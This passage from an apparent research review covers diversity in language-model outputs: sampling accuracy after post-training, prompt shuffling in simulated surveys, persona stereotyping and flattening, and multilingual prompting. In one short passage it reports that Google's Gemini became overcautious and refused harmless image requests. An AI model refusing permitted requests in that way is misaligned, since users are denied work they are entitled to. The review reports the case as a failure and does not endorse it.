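The base models were also unreliable, and all three did badly on both of the harder five-way distributions. Post-training usually made the errors larger, though Llama's post-trained version, for example, matched the 70/30 split almost exactly.

In an Olmo 2 model, the average TV rose at every stage, from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after fine-tuning, 0.41 after preference optimisation and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. This suggests that more than one stage contributes to the loss, although the experiment could not separate each stage's effect from those of earlier stages.

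Two further experiments suggest that instruction tuning, rather than additional training in general, makes sampling worse. A Qwen model with extra training on code but no instruction tuning sampled about as well as its base model. The researchers also took the difference in weights between the Olmo base model and its fine-tuned version, and added different amounts of it to the base model. The TV was 0.24 with none of the difference, 0.32 with all of it and 0.41 with 125% of it.

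Gu and colleagues found a similar pattern in the probabilities for a random digit. A post-trained Olmo 3 model gave the digit 3 a probability of 69%, while its base version gave each digit a probability between 6% and 14%.

### Describing a distribution

Jang and colleagues then tried ten prompts on GPT-4o, using the same five tasks. In eight of the prompts, they asked for one answer per call, and in the other two they asked the model to describe the whole distribution.

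| Prompt | Average TV |
|---|---|
| Plain request for one answer | 0.52 |
| Report of how often the model had given each answer | 0.47 |
| Apology for unclear instructions, with the target restated | 0.48 |
| Feedback about "the assistant" in the third person | 0.50 |
| Explicit warning about mode collapse | 0.52 |
| Twenty example answers in the right proportions | 0.50 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.43 |
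| Sampling algorithm to follow | 0.48 |
| *List of 20 answers* | 0.03 |
| *Stated probability for each answer* | 0.03 |

The sampling algorithm required the model to think of a random number u between 0 and 1 and use it to select an answer. For the 70/30 split, any u below 0.7 means A. The model's numbers all fell between 0.23 and 0.65, so it returned A every time even though it followed the algorithm correctly. On two of the five-way tasks, the model's answer was usually not the one selected by the number it had written.

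The lists of 20 and the stated probabilities both succeeded because neither required the model to make independent random choices. The lists had the right proportions, but their order was almost the same each time. With the stated probabilities, ordinary software did the random drawing. Verbalized Sampling also asks the model to describe a distribution, by giving several answers with a probability for each.

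Describing is easy in these tasks because the prompt contains the correct percentages and the model can copy them. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025), an earlier experiment on coin flips, tested recognition separately from copying. Llama-3.1-70B was good at judging whether a set of flips matched a stated probability, but poor at producing flips that did.

Asking a model to describe a distribution can also fail. Arabi and colleagues found that the probabilities their 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote were as inaccurate as its draws, with a median total variation distance of 0.71. Long lists of values are unreliable too. When Zhao and colleagues asked for 1,000 values in one reply, the median model passed the test for only 7% of distributions.

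### Simulated survey answers

Survey questions are a harder test of describing, because the prompt does not state the correct distribution. Jang and colleagues compared three methods on GPT-4o using 100 Pew Research Center questions, each with a five-point answer scale. They measured error as the total variation distance (TV) from the distribution of respondents' answers.

| Method | Calls per question | Average error (TV) |
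|---|---|---|
| One answer from each of 100 personas | 100 | 0.46 |
| The same personas, with shuffled prompts | 100 | 0.36 |
| Description of the population's answers | 1 | 0.22 |

A persona here is a description of a person by race, sex, age, education, income and party. Many real people fit each description and disagree with one another, but the model's answers showed little of that disagreement. When the researchers repeated 100 combinations of persona and question 50 times each, the model gave the same answer every time for 57 of them.

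Choosing personas to match the people who had answered each question did not help, with an error of 0.48. Describing was also more accurate than personas where the model had weaker information about public opinion. On the 25 questions that the model described worst, the error was 0.34 for describing and 0.49 for personas.

A description is not enough for a simulation that needs a separate answer from each person. For that purpose, Jang and colleagues proposed Prompt-Perturbed Argyle, named after the lead author of an early silicon-sampling study. It randomly varies three features of the prompt from call to call:

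- the order of the answer options (four versions)
- the phrasing of the question (three versions)
- the position of the persona in the prompt (three versions)

This gives 36 combinations without changing the persona or adding calls. The method reduced the error by 21%. In a test on 13 questions, changing only the order of the options gave 60% of the reduction, and changing only the phrasing gave 56%. Changing both gave 99%, so the position of the persona hardly mattered.

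Shuffling also reduced the error on the 100 questions by 34% to 37% in three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It was less reliable on 24 questions with two to four options. On the two-option questions, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's error from 0.15 to 0.22.

Jang and colleagues do not explain why the order of the options has such a large effect. Gu and colleagues saw the same sensitivity when they asked a model to choose randomly from "left, right, up, down, fire". The model favoured "up", but after they moved "up" and "down" to the front of the list, it favoured "left" and "right".

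### Shuffled prompts against a higher temperature

To find out why shuffling works, Jang and colleagues measured the entropy of each persona's repeated answers to 20 of the questions. They used five personas per question and called the model 50 times for each persona-question pair. With the standard prompt, the average entropy was 0.145 nats, out of a maximum of 1.61 for five options. The table shows how three changes affected the entropy and the error.

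| Change | Entropy added (nats) | Reduction in error (TV) | Reduction per nat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled prompts | 0.417 | 0.112 | 0.27 |
| Temperature of 1.5 | 0.069 | 0.015 | 0.21 |
| Varied whitespace, punctuation and prefix | 0.003 | −0.002 | – |

Shuffling the prompts and raising the temperature reduced the error by similar amounts per nat of added entropy. Shuffling reduced the error more overall, mainly because it added six times as much entropy.

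The decomposition helps explain the difference. Temperature acted on a single prompt whose probabilities were already concentrated on one answer, so changing it could add little entropy. Shuffling made the model favour different answers on different calls, which added mutual information between the prompt and the answer. Varying the whitespace also produced many prompts, but the answers barely depended on them, so the mutual information stayed close to zero.

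Across the 20 questions, those that gained more entropy from shuffling also tended to gain more accuracy, with a correlation of 0.73. But once the model's answers are as spread out as the public's, more entropy will increase the error.

The comparison also covers only one model, 20 questions and one raised temperature, and the figure of 0.21 comes from an improvement of only 0.015. A separate test on 13 questions tried several temperatures from 0.7 to 1.5, and the best achieved about 15% of the reduction from shuffling. This supports the finding that temperature had a small effect on GPT-4o's survey answers, but does not establish that a nat from temperature is generally worth as much as a nat from a prompt edit.

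### Is the added variety more than noise?

A lower error does not prove that the new answers are realistic. Suppose the public's answers on a five-point scale are 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10%. A model that always chooses the middle option has a TV of 0.6, while one that chooses uniformly at random has a TV of 0.2. If shuffling the options only made the model's choices more random, the error would probably still fall.

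Jang and colleagues ran three tests to distinguish structured variation from noise. The first compared personas who leaned Democratic with those who leaned Republican. Random noise would blur the differences between the two groups, but the number of questions with a significant difference rose from 27 to 33 out of 50. Part of that increase may have occurred because the number of questions on which every persona gave the same answer fell from six to two, since a question can show a difference between groups only if the answers vary.

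The second test checked whether the party differences matched those in the Pew data. The correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.68, and the share of questions with the right direction of difference rose from 64% to 76%. This is the most relevant evidence, since noise would not be expected to improve the match. But the test covered only 25 questions, so the rise from 64% to 76% is a change of three questions.

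The third test used two open Qwen models and compared the shuffled answers with the distribution each model gave when asked to describe the population. In Qwen3-8B, shuffling reduced the TV between the pooled answers and the description from 0.51 to 0.29. The shuffled answers were closer to the description than to an even spread (0.36). Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern. However, a mixture of the model's original answer and noise could also pass this test if the original answer was the most common one in the description.

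The three tests suggest that shuffling adds some real structure, but they do not show how much of the improvement comes from it. None of them compares the method's error with that of answers chosen uniformly at random.

### Open-ended questions

Open-ended questions have no answer options to shuffle, but rephrasing them can still make the answers more varied. Jang and colleagues asked four open models five open-ended survey questions, such as what someone's occupation was or which US city they lived in. They compared one fixed prompt with ten paraphrases, using 200 calls for each. Paraphrasing raised the entropy of the answers by 0.98 nats on average, while changing whitespace and punctuation raised it by 0.01.

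Paraphrasing the prompt raised entropy most where the fixed prompt produced the least variety. For the question about a city, Qwen3-8B's entropy rose from 0.38 to 2.37 nats. Paraphrasing reduced entropy in two of the 20 combinations of model and question, both of which already had varied answers. Entropy measures only the spread of the answers, not whether they resemble those of real people.

Temperature had a much smaller effect in a separate experiment on generating ideas. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 increased the number of categories among 990 ideas from 22 to 23. At a temperature of 2, the output was often too garbled to categorise.

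## Does naming groups or personas in the prompt widen who is represented?

Shuffling or rephrasing a prompt can make a model's answers more varied, but the user can't control whose identities or views the new answers contain. Users can name groups in the prompt to try to get that control. They may want a list of famous scientists to include a mix of people, or want each answer in a simulated survey to be one that a particular kind of person would give. Prompts have done better at producing a mix of people than at imitating any one group.

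### A mix of people in one answer

When asked "Can you recommend a few CEOs to follow?", Google's 540-billion-parameter model Flan-PaLM named Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Steve Jobs. *Improving Diversity of Demographic Representation in Large Language Models* (Lahoti, Blumm and colleagues, 2023) introduced the People Diversity Dataset, a set of requests to name people in 105 professions, to measure how common such lists are. Software finds the people named in each reply, looks up their gender and ethnicity in a database, and calculates the entropy of each attribute. A list split evenly between men and women scores 1 bit for gender. Because each reply is scored separately, the measure doesn't capture variety between replies.

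The simplest prompt edit is to ask for diversity. Adding an instruction to answer "such that it has diversity" raised average entropy only from 0.04 to 0.10 bits for ethnicity and from 0.02 to 0.03 bits for gender. Human raters comparing the replies side by side also saw almost no difference.

However, the model could recognise a lack of diversity when asked to criticise its own reply. Lahoti and colleagues built a method on this ability, called collective critiques and self-voting:

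1. The model answers the request as usual.
2. It writes five critiques, each identifying ways in which the answer lacks diversity and suggesting an improvement.
3. It receives all the critiques as a list and writes five revised answers.
4. It receives all the revisions and votes on which is the most diverse and best answers the question. The revision with the most votes becomes the final answer.

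The steps can be repeated, but the results below come from a single round. All the methods used a temperature of 0.7.

| Prompt | Ethnicity (bits) | Gender (bits) | Replies that name people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.04 | 0.02 | 26% |
| Instruction to be diverse | 0.10 | 0.03 | 24% |
| Five example answers | 0.77 | 0.25 | 80% |
| Critiques and voting | 0.76 | 0.33 | 93% |
| Critiques and voting, with examples | 1.08 | 0.49 | 96% |

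Some of the improvement came from the model naming people more often, as the last column shows. A reply that names nobody counts as zero entropy, and the plain request produced names only about a quarter of the time. Among the replies that did name people, the average entropy for ethnicity works out at roughly 0.15 bits for the plain request and 0.82 for critiques and voting, so the method also increased the ethnic diversity of the people named. The lists were still far from balanced. The best gender score, 0.49 bits, is about what a list of eight men and one woman would get.

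Including five example answers in the prompt increased ethnic diversity as much as critiques and voting did, with only one call to the model. But the examples were less reliable on other requests. When the user asked for a specific group, such as female musicians, the prompt with examples was the most likely to produce people outside it. Critiques and voting mostly kept to the requested group while still varying ethnicity. On cultural questions, such as one about favourite cities, raters compared the replies with those to the plain request on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5. The examples scored only 0.08 for diversity, compared with 0.47 for critiques and voting.

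Most of the method's benefit came from pooling several critiques, and voting added a little. A single answer takes more than ten generations, which is a lot of computation if the user could get a similar list by naming the groups they want. Lahoti and colleagues tested only Flan-PaLM, a model from 2022, so current models may respond better to a simple request for diversity.

### When a mix is wrong

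Google's Gemini chatbot produced demographic variety where it didn't belong. Google paused the chatbot's image generation in February 2024 after critics objected to its depictions of historical figures (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*). The images included Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, according to Gizmodo (2024), and Gemini also appeared to refuse requests for pictures of white people.

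Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained what went wrong in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, since someone who asks for a picture of football players probably wants that. The tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become too cautious and was refusing harmless requests.

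Raghavan attributes the errors to "tuning", which could mean retraining the model, rewriting users' prompts or both. The case therefore shows a risk of demographic steering in general, not specifically of prompt edits. The test with female musicians doesn't cover cases like this one, because its request stated the constraint. A request for Vikings only implies a constraint, so the system has to work out from the context whether variety would be accurate.

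### A mix of opinions

A user may also want one reply to cover a range of views. Hayati, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can We Extract Diverse Perspectives from Large Language Models?*, tried to get as many different opinions as possible about statements such as "It's good to be a hard worker."

Criteria-based prompting asks a model for opinions "from different people". For each opinion, the model gives a stance (agree or disagree), a few words naming the values behind it, and an explanation. Naming different values should lead to different arguments. For example, GPT-4 listed "productivity, success, goals" when supporting hard work and "leisure, family, health" when opposing it.

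The table shows the average embedding distance between the explanations for 500 statements about social norms. Except in the last row, the prompt included one worked example with ten opinions.

| Model | Without criteria | With criteria |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Mixtral | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4o | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
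| GPT-4, no example | 0.32 | 0.29 |

Criteria helped the weaker models and made little difference to the stronger ones. On a second set of statements, taken from an online debating forum, they also helped GPT-4o, raising its score from 0.35 to 0.38. When the prompt included no example, criteria made GPT-4's opinions less varied, possibly because the prompt didn't make clear what "criteria" meant. Five examples produced less variety than one, as the models' output stayed closer to the examples.

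Hayati and colleagues used step-by-step recall to find the point at which a model stops producing new answers. They asked the model for one opinion, then repeatedly asked for more, up to a total of 20. GPT-4 grouped criteria with similar meanings, such as "joy" and "happiness", and they measured diversity by the number of groups. For social norms, the median was eight groups of criteria for agreeing and seven for disagreeing. For deciding whether a text was hate speech, it was four or five. For continuing a story, which leaves far more room for variety, it was 20.

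Crowdworkers wrote opinions on some of the same statements. Their combined answers contained 9 to 11 groups of criteria per stance, compared with about 8 for GPT-4. One person usually produced fewer than GPT-4, while two people together matched or exceeded it. The method is therefore useful for finding arguments someone might have missed. It does not measure how common each view is, because a view held by 2% of the public and one held by 60% can each appear once. Hayati and colleagues did not compare the opinions with polling data.

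### Answering as a described person

In persona prompting, the user tells the model to answer as someone with a given description, such as a Hispanic woman or a Democrat. If the model imitated each persona well, pooling the answers from a representative set of personas would reproduce the variety of a population.

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), an early large test, compared the answers of nine models with those of 60 US demographic groups on 1,498 Pew survey questions. The researchers told the models which group to represent in three ways: as the answer to an earlier survey question, as a short biography, or as an instruction to pretend to be a member. Most models' answers moved modestly closer to the group's real answers. Groups that the models represented poorly without a persona, such as widowed people and those aged 65 and over,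 remained poorly represented.

The wording of the persona also matters. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, tested nine types of prompt on five open models, combining three ways of assigning the role with three ways of conveying race and gender. The prompt assigned the role directly ("You are…"), described someone in the third person ("Think of…") or presented the identity as answers in an interview. It conveyed race and gender through a title and surname ("Ms. Garcia"), a plain description ("a Hispanic woman") or labelled categories. The personas covered 15 groups, combining five racial or ethnic categories with three genders.

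For each persona prompt, the models wrote 100 self-descriptions and 100 social media profiles. Lutz and colleagues measured how much the texts varied within each group. They also counted "marked words", which are significantly more common in a group's texts than in those of a reference group of White or male personas. They treated a high count as a warning sign, reasoning that real people's self-descriptions do not divide neatly by race and gender.

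Nonbinary personas had the least varied self-descriptions and generally the most marked words, while male personas were among the most varied. Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas also did worse than other ethnic groups. The marked words followed familiar stereotypes:

| Persona | Examples of marked words |
|---|---|
| Black woman | strength, resilience, ancestors |
| Middle Eastern man | hospitality, faith, ancient |
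| Hispanic man | proud, family, salsa |
| Asian nonbinary person | identity, gender, heritage |
| White man | outdoor, computer, beer |

Some models switched languages. When the prompt was in the third person with a plain description, OLMo-2-32B wrote 98.8% of its self-descriptions for Hispanic personas in a language other than English, compared with 0.2% for other groups. In the interview format, it always used English for Hispanic personas.

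Surnames and interviews also reduced the number of marked words in all five models, and usually made the texts within a group more varied. But some surnames that are common among Black Americans misled the models into describing people living in France.

On 100 survey questions, the interview format brought the best model, OLMo-2-7B, slightly closer to the real answers. Its average distance from them fell from 0.14 with direct prompts to 0.12 with interviews that used a plain description of the persona. Random answers would score 0.25, and the larger Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B did worse than that. Llama put more than 99.9% of its probability on one option in 88% of cases, although that option was often the one most people in the group had chosen. Jang and colleagues found the same failure with GPT-4o.

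### Does a persona bring the model closer to the group?

A persona can change the answers without making them more accurate. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested this by asking 23 open models to rate the politeness of emails, the intimacy of tweets and the offensiveness of Reddit comments on five-point scales. They compared each model's probabilities for the five ratings with the ratings of real annotators from a given group, with and without that group's profile in the prompt.

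Their similarity score is 1 minus the earth mover's distance divided by 4. The distance measures how much probability has to move, and how many steps along the scale, to turn one distribution into the other. A score of 1 means the distributions match perfectly, and 0 means one is entirely at one end of the scale and the other is entirely at the opposite end.

Without a profile, the post-trained models matched White annotators better than Black or Asian ones, and college graduates better than people with less education. Adding profiles to base models improved the match for every group on average. In post-trained models the average effect was close to zero, but the match improved slightly for White and male annotators and worsened for Black, Asian and female ones.

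Scores fell most for offensiveness, where the Black profile lowered the score by 0.074, equivalent to moving about 30% of the probability one step further from the group's ratings. The score fell by 0.035 for both women and Asian annotators, and by 0.087 for a profile that specified a Black woman.

To find out why, Occhipinti and colleagues measured how far each group's actual average rating was from the overall average, then compared that with how much the profile changed the model's rating. The figures below are for offensiveness in post-trained models, on a scale from 0 to 1.

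| Group | Real difference | Change caused by the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |

The models exaggerated a real difference for Black annotators and invented one for women, whose ratings were almost the same as the average.

An improved score can also be misleading, as the politeness ratings show. The models rated emails as much less polite than people did, averaging 0.38 compared with 0.58. Adding a profile tended to raise the models' ratings, which improved the match whether or not the group differed from others. The Asian profile raised them too, although Asian annotators gave lower ratings than average. Only 5 of the 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction of the group's real difference. A better match after adding a persona may therefore come from correcting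 the models' general error rather than from knowledge of the group.

Each text had only about six human ratings in total, so a group's "distribution" for one comment could come from one or two people. Occhipinti and colleagues checked their group comparisons with a measure that uses only the most common rating, so sparse data probably don't explain the whole pattern. The results also don't apply to every task. In Lutz and colleagues' survey test, Black personas were the closest to real opinions and White personas the furthest away.

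### The argument that personas flatten groups

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) argue that these problems result from how developers train language models.

A model asked to speak as a member of a group may misportray that group. Most online text does not state the author's race, gender or disability, and when a text does mention a group, the author may well be an outsider. A model told to speak as a blind person may therefore draw on what sighted people write about blindness.

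Training rewards the model for predicting likely text, so it will flatten groups. Its repeated answers for one identity will be too similar and miss differences within the group, such as those between Black and White women.

Using race or gender to generate variety essentialises them, treating them as fixed sources of difference between people even when the question has nothing to do with them. For example, when asked to reply to a friend's post as a Black woman, GPT-4 used openings such as "Hey girl!"

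The researchers tested the first two claims by recruiting 3,200 people and comparing their answers with those of four models from 2023: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two smaller open models. The study covered 16 identities, with 100 answers for each group and question. Some participants answered as themselves, and others as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers could then check whether a model's answers were closer to the group's own or to an outsider's imitation.

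The models' answers about what it is like to have a given identity in the United States were mostly closer to the imitations for three personas. Across four models and six similarity measures, this was true in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for nonbinary people. For example, when GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a visually impaired person, it mentioned that it could not fully see images of crowds at the border. The result for White people suggests that misportrayal is not limited to minorities. Wang and colleagues suggest that White people seldom comment on their own race, so much of the text that mentions it comes from others.

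The effect depended on the task. On political questions, it appeared for women and Generation Z but was weaker for White people. The researchers found no misportrayal when participants rated whether messages were toxic or rewrote text more positively. This need not conflict with the harm that Occhipinti and colleagues found on offensiveness, because the researchers here compared personas with outsiders' imitations on three toxicity messages, while Occhipinti and colleagues compared them with the same model without a persona on 1,500 comments.

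The evidence of flattening is more consistent. All four models gave less varied answers than people did on every question and nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 typically fell into only three of them.

The explanation for flattening is weaker than the measurements. Base models learn by minimising cross-entropy, which for the next token is

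loss = −Σ p(v) ln q(v), with the sum running over all tokens v.

Here p(v) is how often token v comes next in the training text, and q(v) is the probability the model gives it. The loss is lowest when q equals p, so cross-entropy does not in itself favour a single typical answer. If 60% of texts continue one way and 40% another, the best prediction is 60/40, not 100/0.

Post-training is a more likely cause, and all four models had gone through some form of it. In the experiments by Occhipinti and colleagues, the normalised entropy of the ratings averaged 0.92 in base models and 0.27 in post-trained ones. Without profiles, the base models matched the annotators less well, so they were not better judges overall. But the comparison suggests that, contrary to what Wang and colleagues argue, learning from online text does not make flattening unavoidable. Their explanation of misportrayal does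 not depend on the loss function, so this objection does not affect it.

### How pooled answers can hide the loss

Personas can make answers more varied overall but more uniform within each group. Suppose two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question. In the invented figures below, the real groups differ slightly, but every persona gives its group's majority answer.

| | Yes in group 1 | Yes in group 2 | Yes overall |
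|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Personas | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Overall, the personas match real people exactly, with a TV of zero and an entropy of 1 bit in both rows. But the entropy decomposition from the previous section gives different results for the two. Among real people, 0.97 bits come from disagreement within the groups and 0.03 from differences between them, while among the personas the whole bit comes from differences between groups. The simulation therefore looks accurate in total even though it is off by 40 percentage points in each group.

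In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) tested the small model Phi-3 Mini on 193 questions from the World Values Survey. They gave it personas for ten groups, including Germans, women, conservatives and people over 45, and drew 500 answers per question for each group. Compared with the plain prompt, the personas brought the distribution of answers closer to the real group's for every group except liberals. But they also reduced the variance of answers within groups, which was already too low without them. The model often gave one stereotypical answer almost every time.

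Williams and colleagues also tested whether answers to different questions were correlated in the same way as in the survey. In a real population, for example, groups that attach more importance to family may also show more respect for authority. They calculated each group's average answer to every question, measured how strongly each pair of questions was correlated across the ten groups, and compared the pattern of correlations with the survey's.

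| Source of the answers | Match with the survey's correlations |
|---|---|
| Randomly shuffled survey averages | 0.00 |
| Personas | 0.16 |
| Two random halves of the survey | 1.00 |

A perfect match would score 1. The personas did better than chance but reproduced little of the real pattern of correlations between questions. Combining the questions into 12 broad topics raised their score to only 0.24. A version of the model fine-tuned on text from each group matched the answer shares better than the personas did for most groups, but it scored 0.09 on the correlations. A model can therefore get the answers to each question roughly right and still get the relationships between questions wrong.

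This matters to anyone using simulated answers to study which views go together or to divide a public into types. But the test covered only one small model and used group averages. Because the model answered each question separately, the test could not show whether a single simulated person would hold a realistic combination of views.

### Alternatives to naming an identity

Wang and colleagues tested three ways to reduce the problems they describe, the first of which was to replace an identity label with a name, such as "Darnell Pierre" instead of "a Black man". Names often moved the answers for Black men and women closer to what members of those groups wrote, though there were exceptions, and the answers for White men and women did not improve in the same way. Lutz and colleagues also found that surnames helped. Names may work because they often appear alongside text written by people with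 those names, while labels appear in text about a group.

The researchers also tried to undo the flattening by raising GPT-4's temperature from 1.0 to 1.2 and 1.4. At 1.4, the replies became incoherent, which raised the measure of unique words and word pairs to the human level. On the three other measures, which captured meaning or the range of opinions, GPT-4 remained less varied than people at every temperature.

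The third alternative is for people who want a wide range of ideas and do not need them to represent anyone. For example, Wang and colleagues asked for possible harms of an app that rents out personalities, and compared demographic personas with personas based on star signs, Myers-Briggs types, political leanings and short invented biographies with details such as a cat's name or a favourite meal. Each kind of persona had three versions, with 33 replies from each.

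The invented biographies generally produced the widest range of replies in three of the four models. In the fourth, star signs and personality types did well. Every model reached its highest score without the use of race, gender, age or disability, and using no persona usually gave the narrowest range. One of the three measures exaggerates the advantage of biographies, because replies often repeated details from them, and repeating a detail such as a pet cat could count as variety. For a brainstorm, hobbies and habits can therefore replace demographic labels, but a simulated survey still needs the labels because it aims to learn what members of a particular group think.

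## What does prompting in several languages add?

A question in Chinese may produce different answers from the same question in English, because models learn from text in many languages, written by people who know and value different things. *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (Zhong, Yun and Sun, 2024) found that a model's cultural values were fairly consistent within one language but could change when the same question was asked in another. If so, pooling answers from several languages should add variety that repeating the question in one language would not.

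### How multilingual prompting works

Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity*, turned this idea into a method with three steps:

1. The user writes one version of the request in each language, adding cues about the associated culture. The main experiments used English, Chinese and Japanese.
2. The model answers each version separately, and GPT-4o-mini translates the answers into English.
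3. The user pools the answers.

In the basic form, the only cue is that the assistant speaks the language. The enhanced form describes a person with a name, a birthplace and a favourite food, such as Saki Yamaguchi, who was born in Nagoya and likes shabu-shabu. To separate the effect of the language from that of the cues, the researchers also tested multicultural prompting, which gives the same cues with every prompt in English.

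Wang and colleagues joined the three answers together in their experiments, but they suggest that users could also summarise them or pick one at random. Picking at random would give different users different answers, but each user would still see only one.

### Opinions on contested norms

The first task used statements such as "It's wrong to keep your health a secret" that 25% to 75% of human annotators had agreed with. GPT-4o wrote four answer options for each statement, two agreeing and two disagreeing, each with its own reason. The tested model received three prompts per statement and chose one option each time.

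Reason entropy measures the spread over all four options, while agreement entropy only distinguishes agreeing from disagreeing. The researchers divide each by the highest value that three answers can reach. Suppose options A and B agree with the statement, C and D disagree, and the model answers A, A and C. The entropy in nats is

H = −(⅔ ln ⅔ + ⅓ ln ⅓) = 0.637

Three answers that split two to one have an entropy of 0.637. For reasons, the maximum is ln 3, or 1.099, which occurs when all three answers choose different options, so the normalized reason entropy is 0.637 / 1.099 = 0.58. For agreement, three answers cannot split more evenly than two to one, so the maximum is 0.637 and the same split scores 1.

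For a single statement, reason entropy can only be 0, 0.58 or 1, and agreement entropy can only be 0 or 1. Average agreement entropy is therefore the share of statements on which the three answers did not all take the same side.

The table shows average reason entropy. The random personas had jobs, such as nightclub security guard, but no stated culture.

| Prompts | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
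|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English, three phrasings | 0.079 | 0.089 | 0.050 | 0.094 |
| The same, at a temperature of 1.3 | 0.161 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.236 |
| Random personas | 0.166 | 0.128 | 0.135 | 0.143 |
| Basic multicultural | 0.191 | 0.127 | 0.105 | 0.257 |
| Basic multilingual | 0.249 | 0.299 | 0.262 | 0.555 |
| Enhanced multicultural | 0.280 | 0.167 | 0.280 | 0.164 |
| Enhanced multilingual | 0.300 | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.471 |

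In every model, the best multilingual prompts scored 1.8 to 2.4 times as high as raising the temperature or using random personas, whichever scored higher. GPT-4o's three answers took different sides on 7.6% of statements with plain prompts, 12.8% at the higher temperature, 15.0% with random personas and 24.7% with enhanced multilingual prompts. The answers were still quite uniform. If 25% to 75% of a population agrees with a statement, three people chosen at random from it will take different sides 56% to 75% of the time.

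The comparison with temperature is limited because the study tested only one raised setting. The study also collected only one answer per language for each statement, so its results can't separate the entropy due to differences between languages from the entropy due to random sampling.

Mistakes can also look like diversity, because the entropy rises if a model misreads a statement in Japanese and picks a different option. The researchers checked for this with ten questions per language that had one sensible option and three nonsensical ones. GPT-4o made one mistake across the three languages, in Japanese. GPT-4o-mini made none in English but two each in Chinese and Japanese. Ten questions are too few for a reliable error rate, but if GPT-4o-mini's true rate were 20% in both Chinese and Japanese, it would get at least one of those two answers wrong on about a third of the statements. Some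 of its added variety may therefore come from errors.

### Names of people in professions

The second task used the requests for names in the People Diversity Dataset. Each prompt asked for exactly ten names, which gave 30 names per request. GPT-4o-mini labelled each person's nationality, ethnicity and region, and about 90% of the labels were accurate in a manual check. The table shows the average normalised entropy of the three attributes.

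| Prompts | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English, three phrasings | 0.315 | 0.314 | 0.311 | 0.325 |
| The same, at a temperature of 1.3 | 0.344 | 0.345 | 0.357 | – |
| Request to be diverse | 0.370 | 0.349 | 0.341 | 0.322 |
| Random personas | 0.335 | 0.338 | 0.312 | 0.334 |
| Step-by-step recall | 0.378 | 0.363 | 0.359 | 0.377 |
| Basic multicultural | 0.360 | 0.402 | 0.377 | 0.380 |
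| Basic multilingual | 0.415 | 0.426 | 0.402 | 0.427 |
| Enhanced multicultural | 0.378 | 0.390 | 0.409 | 0.382 |
| Enhanced multilingual | 0.384 | 0.413 | 0.428 | 0.388 |

The gains here are much smaller. The best multilingual prompts scored only 1.1 to 1.2 times as high as step-by-step recall, the best of the existing methods. The basic form beat the enhanced one on three of the four models, so a more detailed persona did not reliably help.

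Unlike Lahoti and colleagues, this study scores the pool of lists, which can be varied even if no single list is. For example, a pool of ten Americans, ten Chinese people and ten Japanese people would score 0.32 for nationality and 0.31 for region. GPT-4o's regional score rose from 0.19 with plain prompts to 0.28 with basic multilingual ones, but this could happen even if every list stayed within one region. A user who wants a mix of people in a single list has to combine the lists or use a different method.

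Some of the names were also invented. To measure how many, the researchers sampled 105 names labelled as Chinese from the Chinese part of each method's output. Three annotators searched Google and Wikipedia for each name and reported whether it belonged to someone in the requested profession.

| Cues | Real when asked in Chinese | Real when asked in English |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 87.6% | 73.3% |
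| Enhanced | 92.3% | 81.0% |

This is the clearest evidence for translating the prompt. Multicultural prompting often raised the entropy almost as much as translation did. But with basic cues, about a quarter of its Chinese names were wrong, and those names are included in the entropy. The check covered only Chinese names, so the benefit may differ for other languages.

### How much comes from the language?

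With basic cues, translating the prompts raised reason entropy by 30% in GPT-4o and more than doubled it in the other models. With enhanced cues, translation raised it by less than 10% in GPT-4o and Llama 70B and by 82% in GPT-4o-mini, and nearly tripled it in Llama 8B. Wang and colleagues report an average gain of 9% with enhanced cues on the norms task, excluding Llama 8B, but the scores in their table give about 40%.

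These prompts may differ in more than language. The English versions ask for "the most appropriate choice", while the Chinese and Japanese versions ask the model to judge the question using its cultural and social knowledge. The Chinese and Japanese wording could encourage more distinctive answers, although the researchers say that multilingual prompting also did better with other templates.

They also report that changing the language had no effect by itself in pilot tests, so even the basic form includes a cue. A user who only translates a question may therefore gain less than these results suggest.

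Adding more languages increased diversity further. The researchers compared sets of three, four and five languages, all including English. One series added Chinese, Japanese, Spanish and French, and the other added languages with less training text (Nepali, Thai, Turkish and Ukrainian). GPT-4o gave more varied answers with the first series, while GPT-4o-mini did so with the second. The second series excluded the Llama models because they could not follow instructions well enough in those languages.

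Part of the increase on the norms task is an effect of the measure. If a model disagrees with a statement 10% of the time in every language, its expected agreement entropy is 0.27 with three answers and 0.33 with five, even after normalisation. The entropy rises because a larger sample is more likely to include the rare answer.

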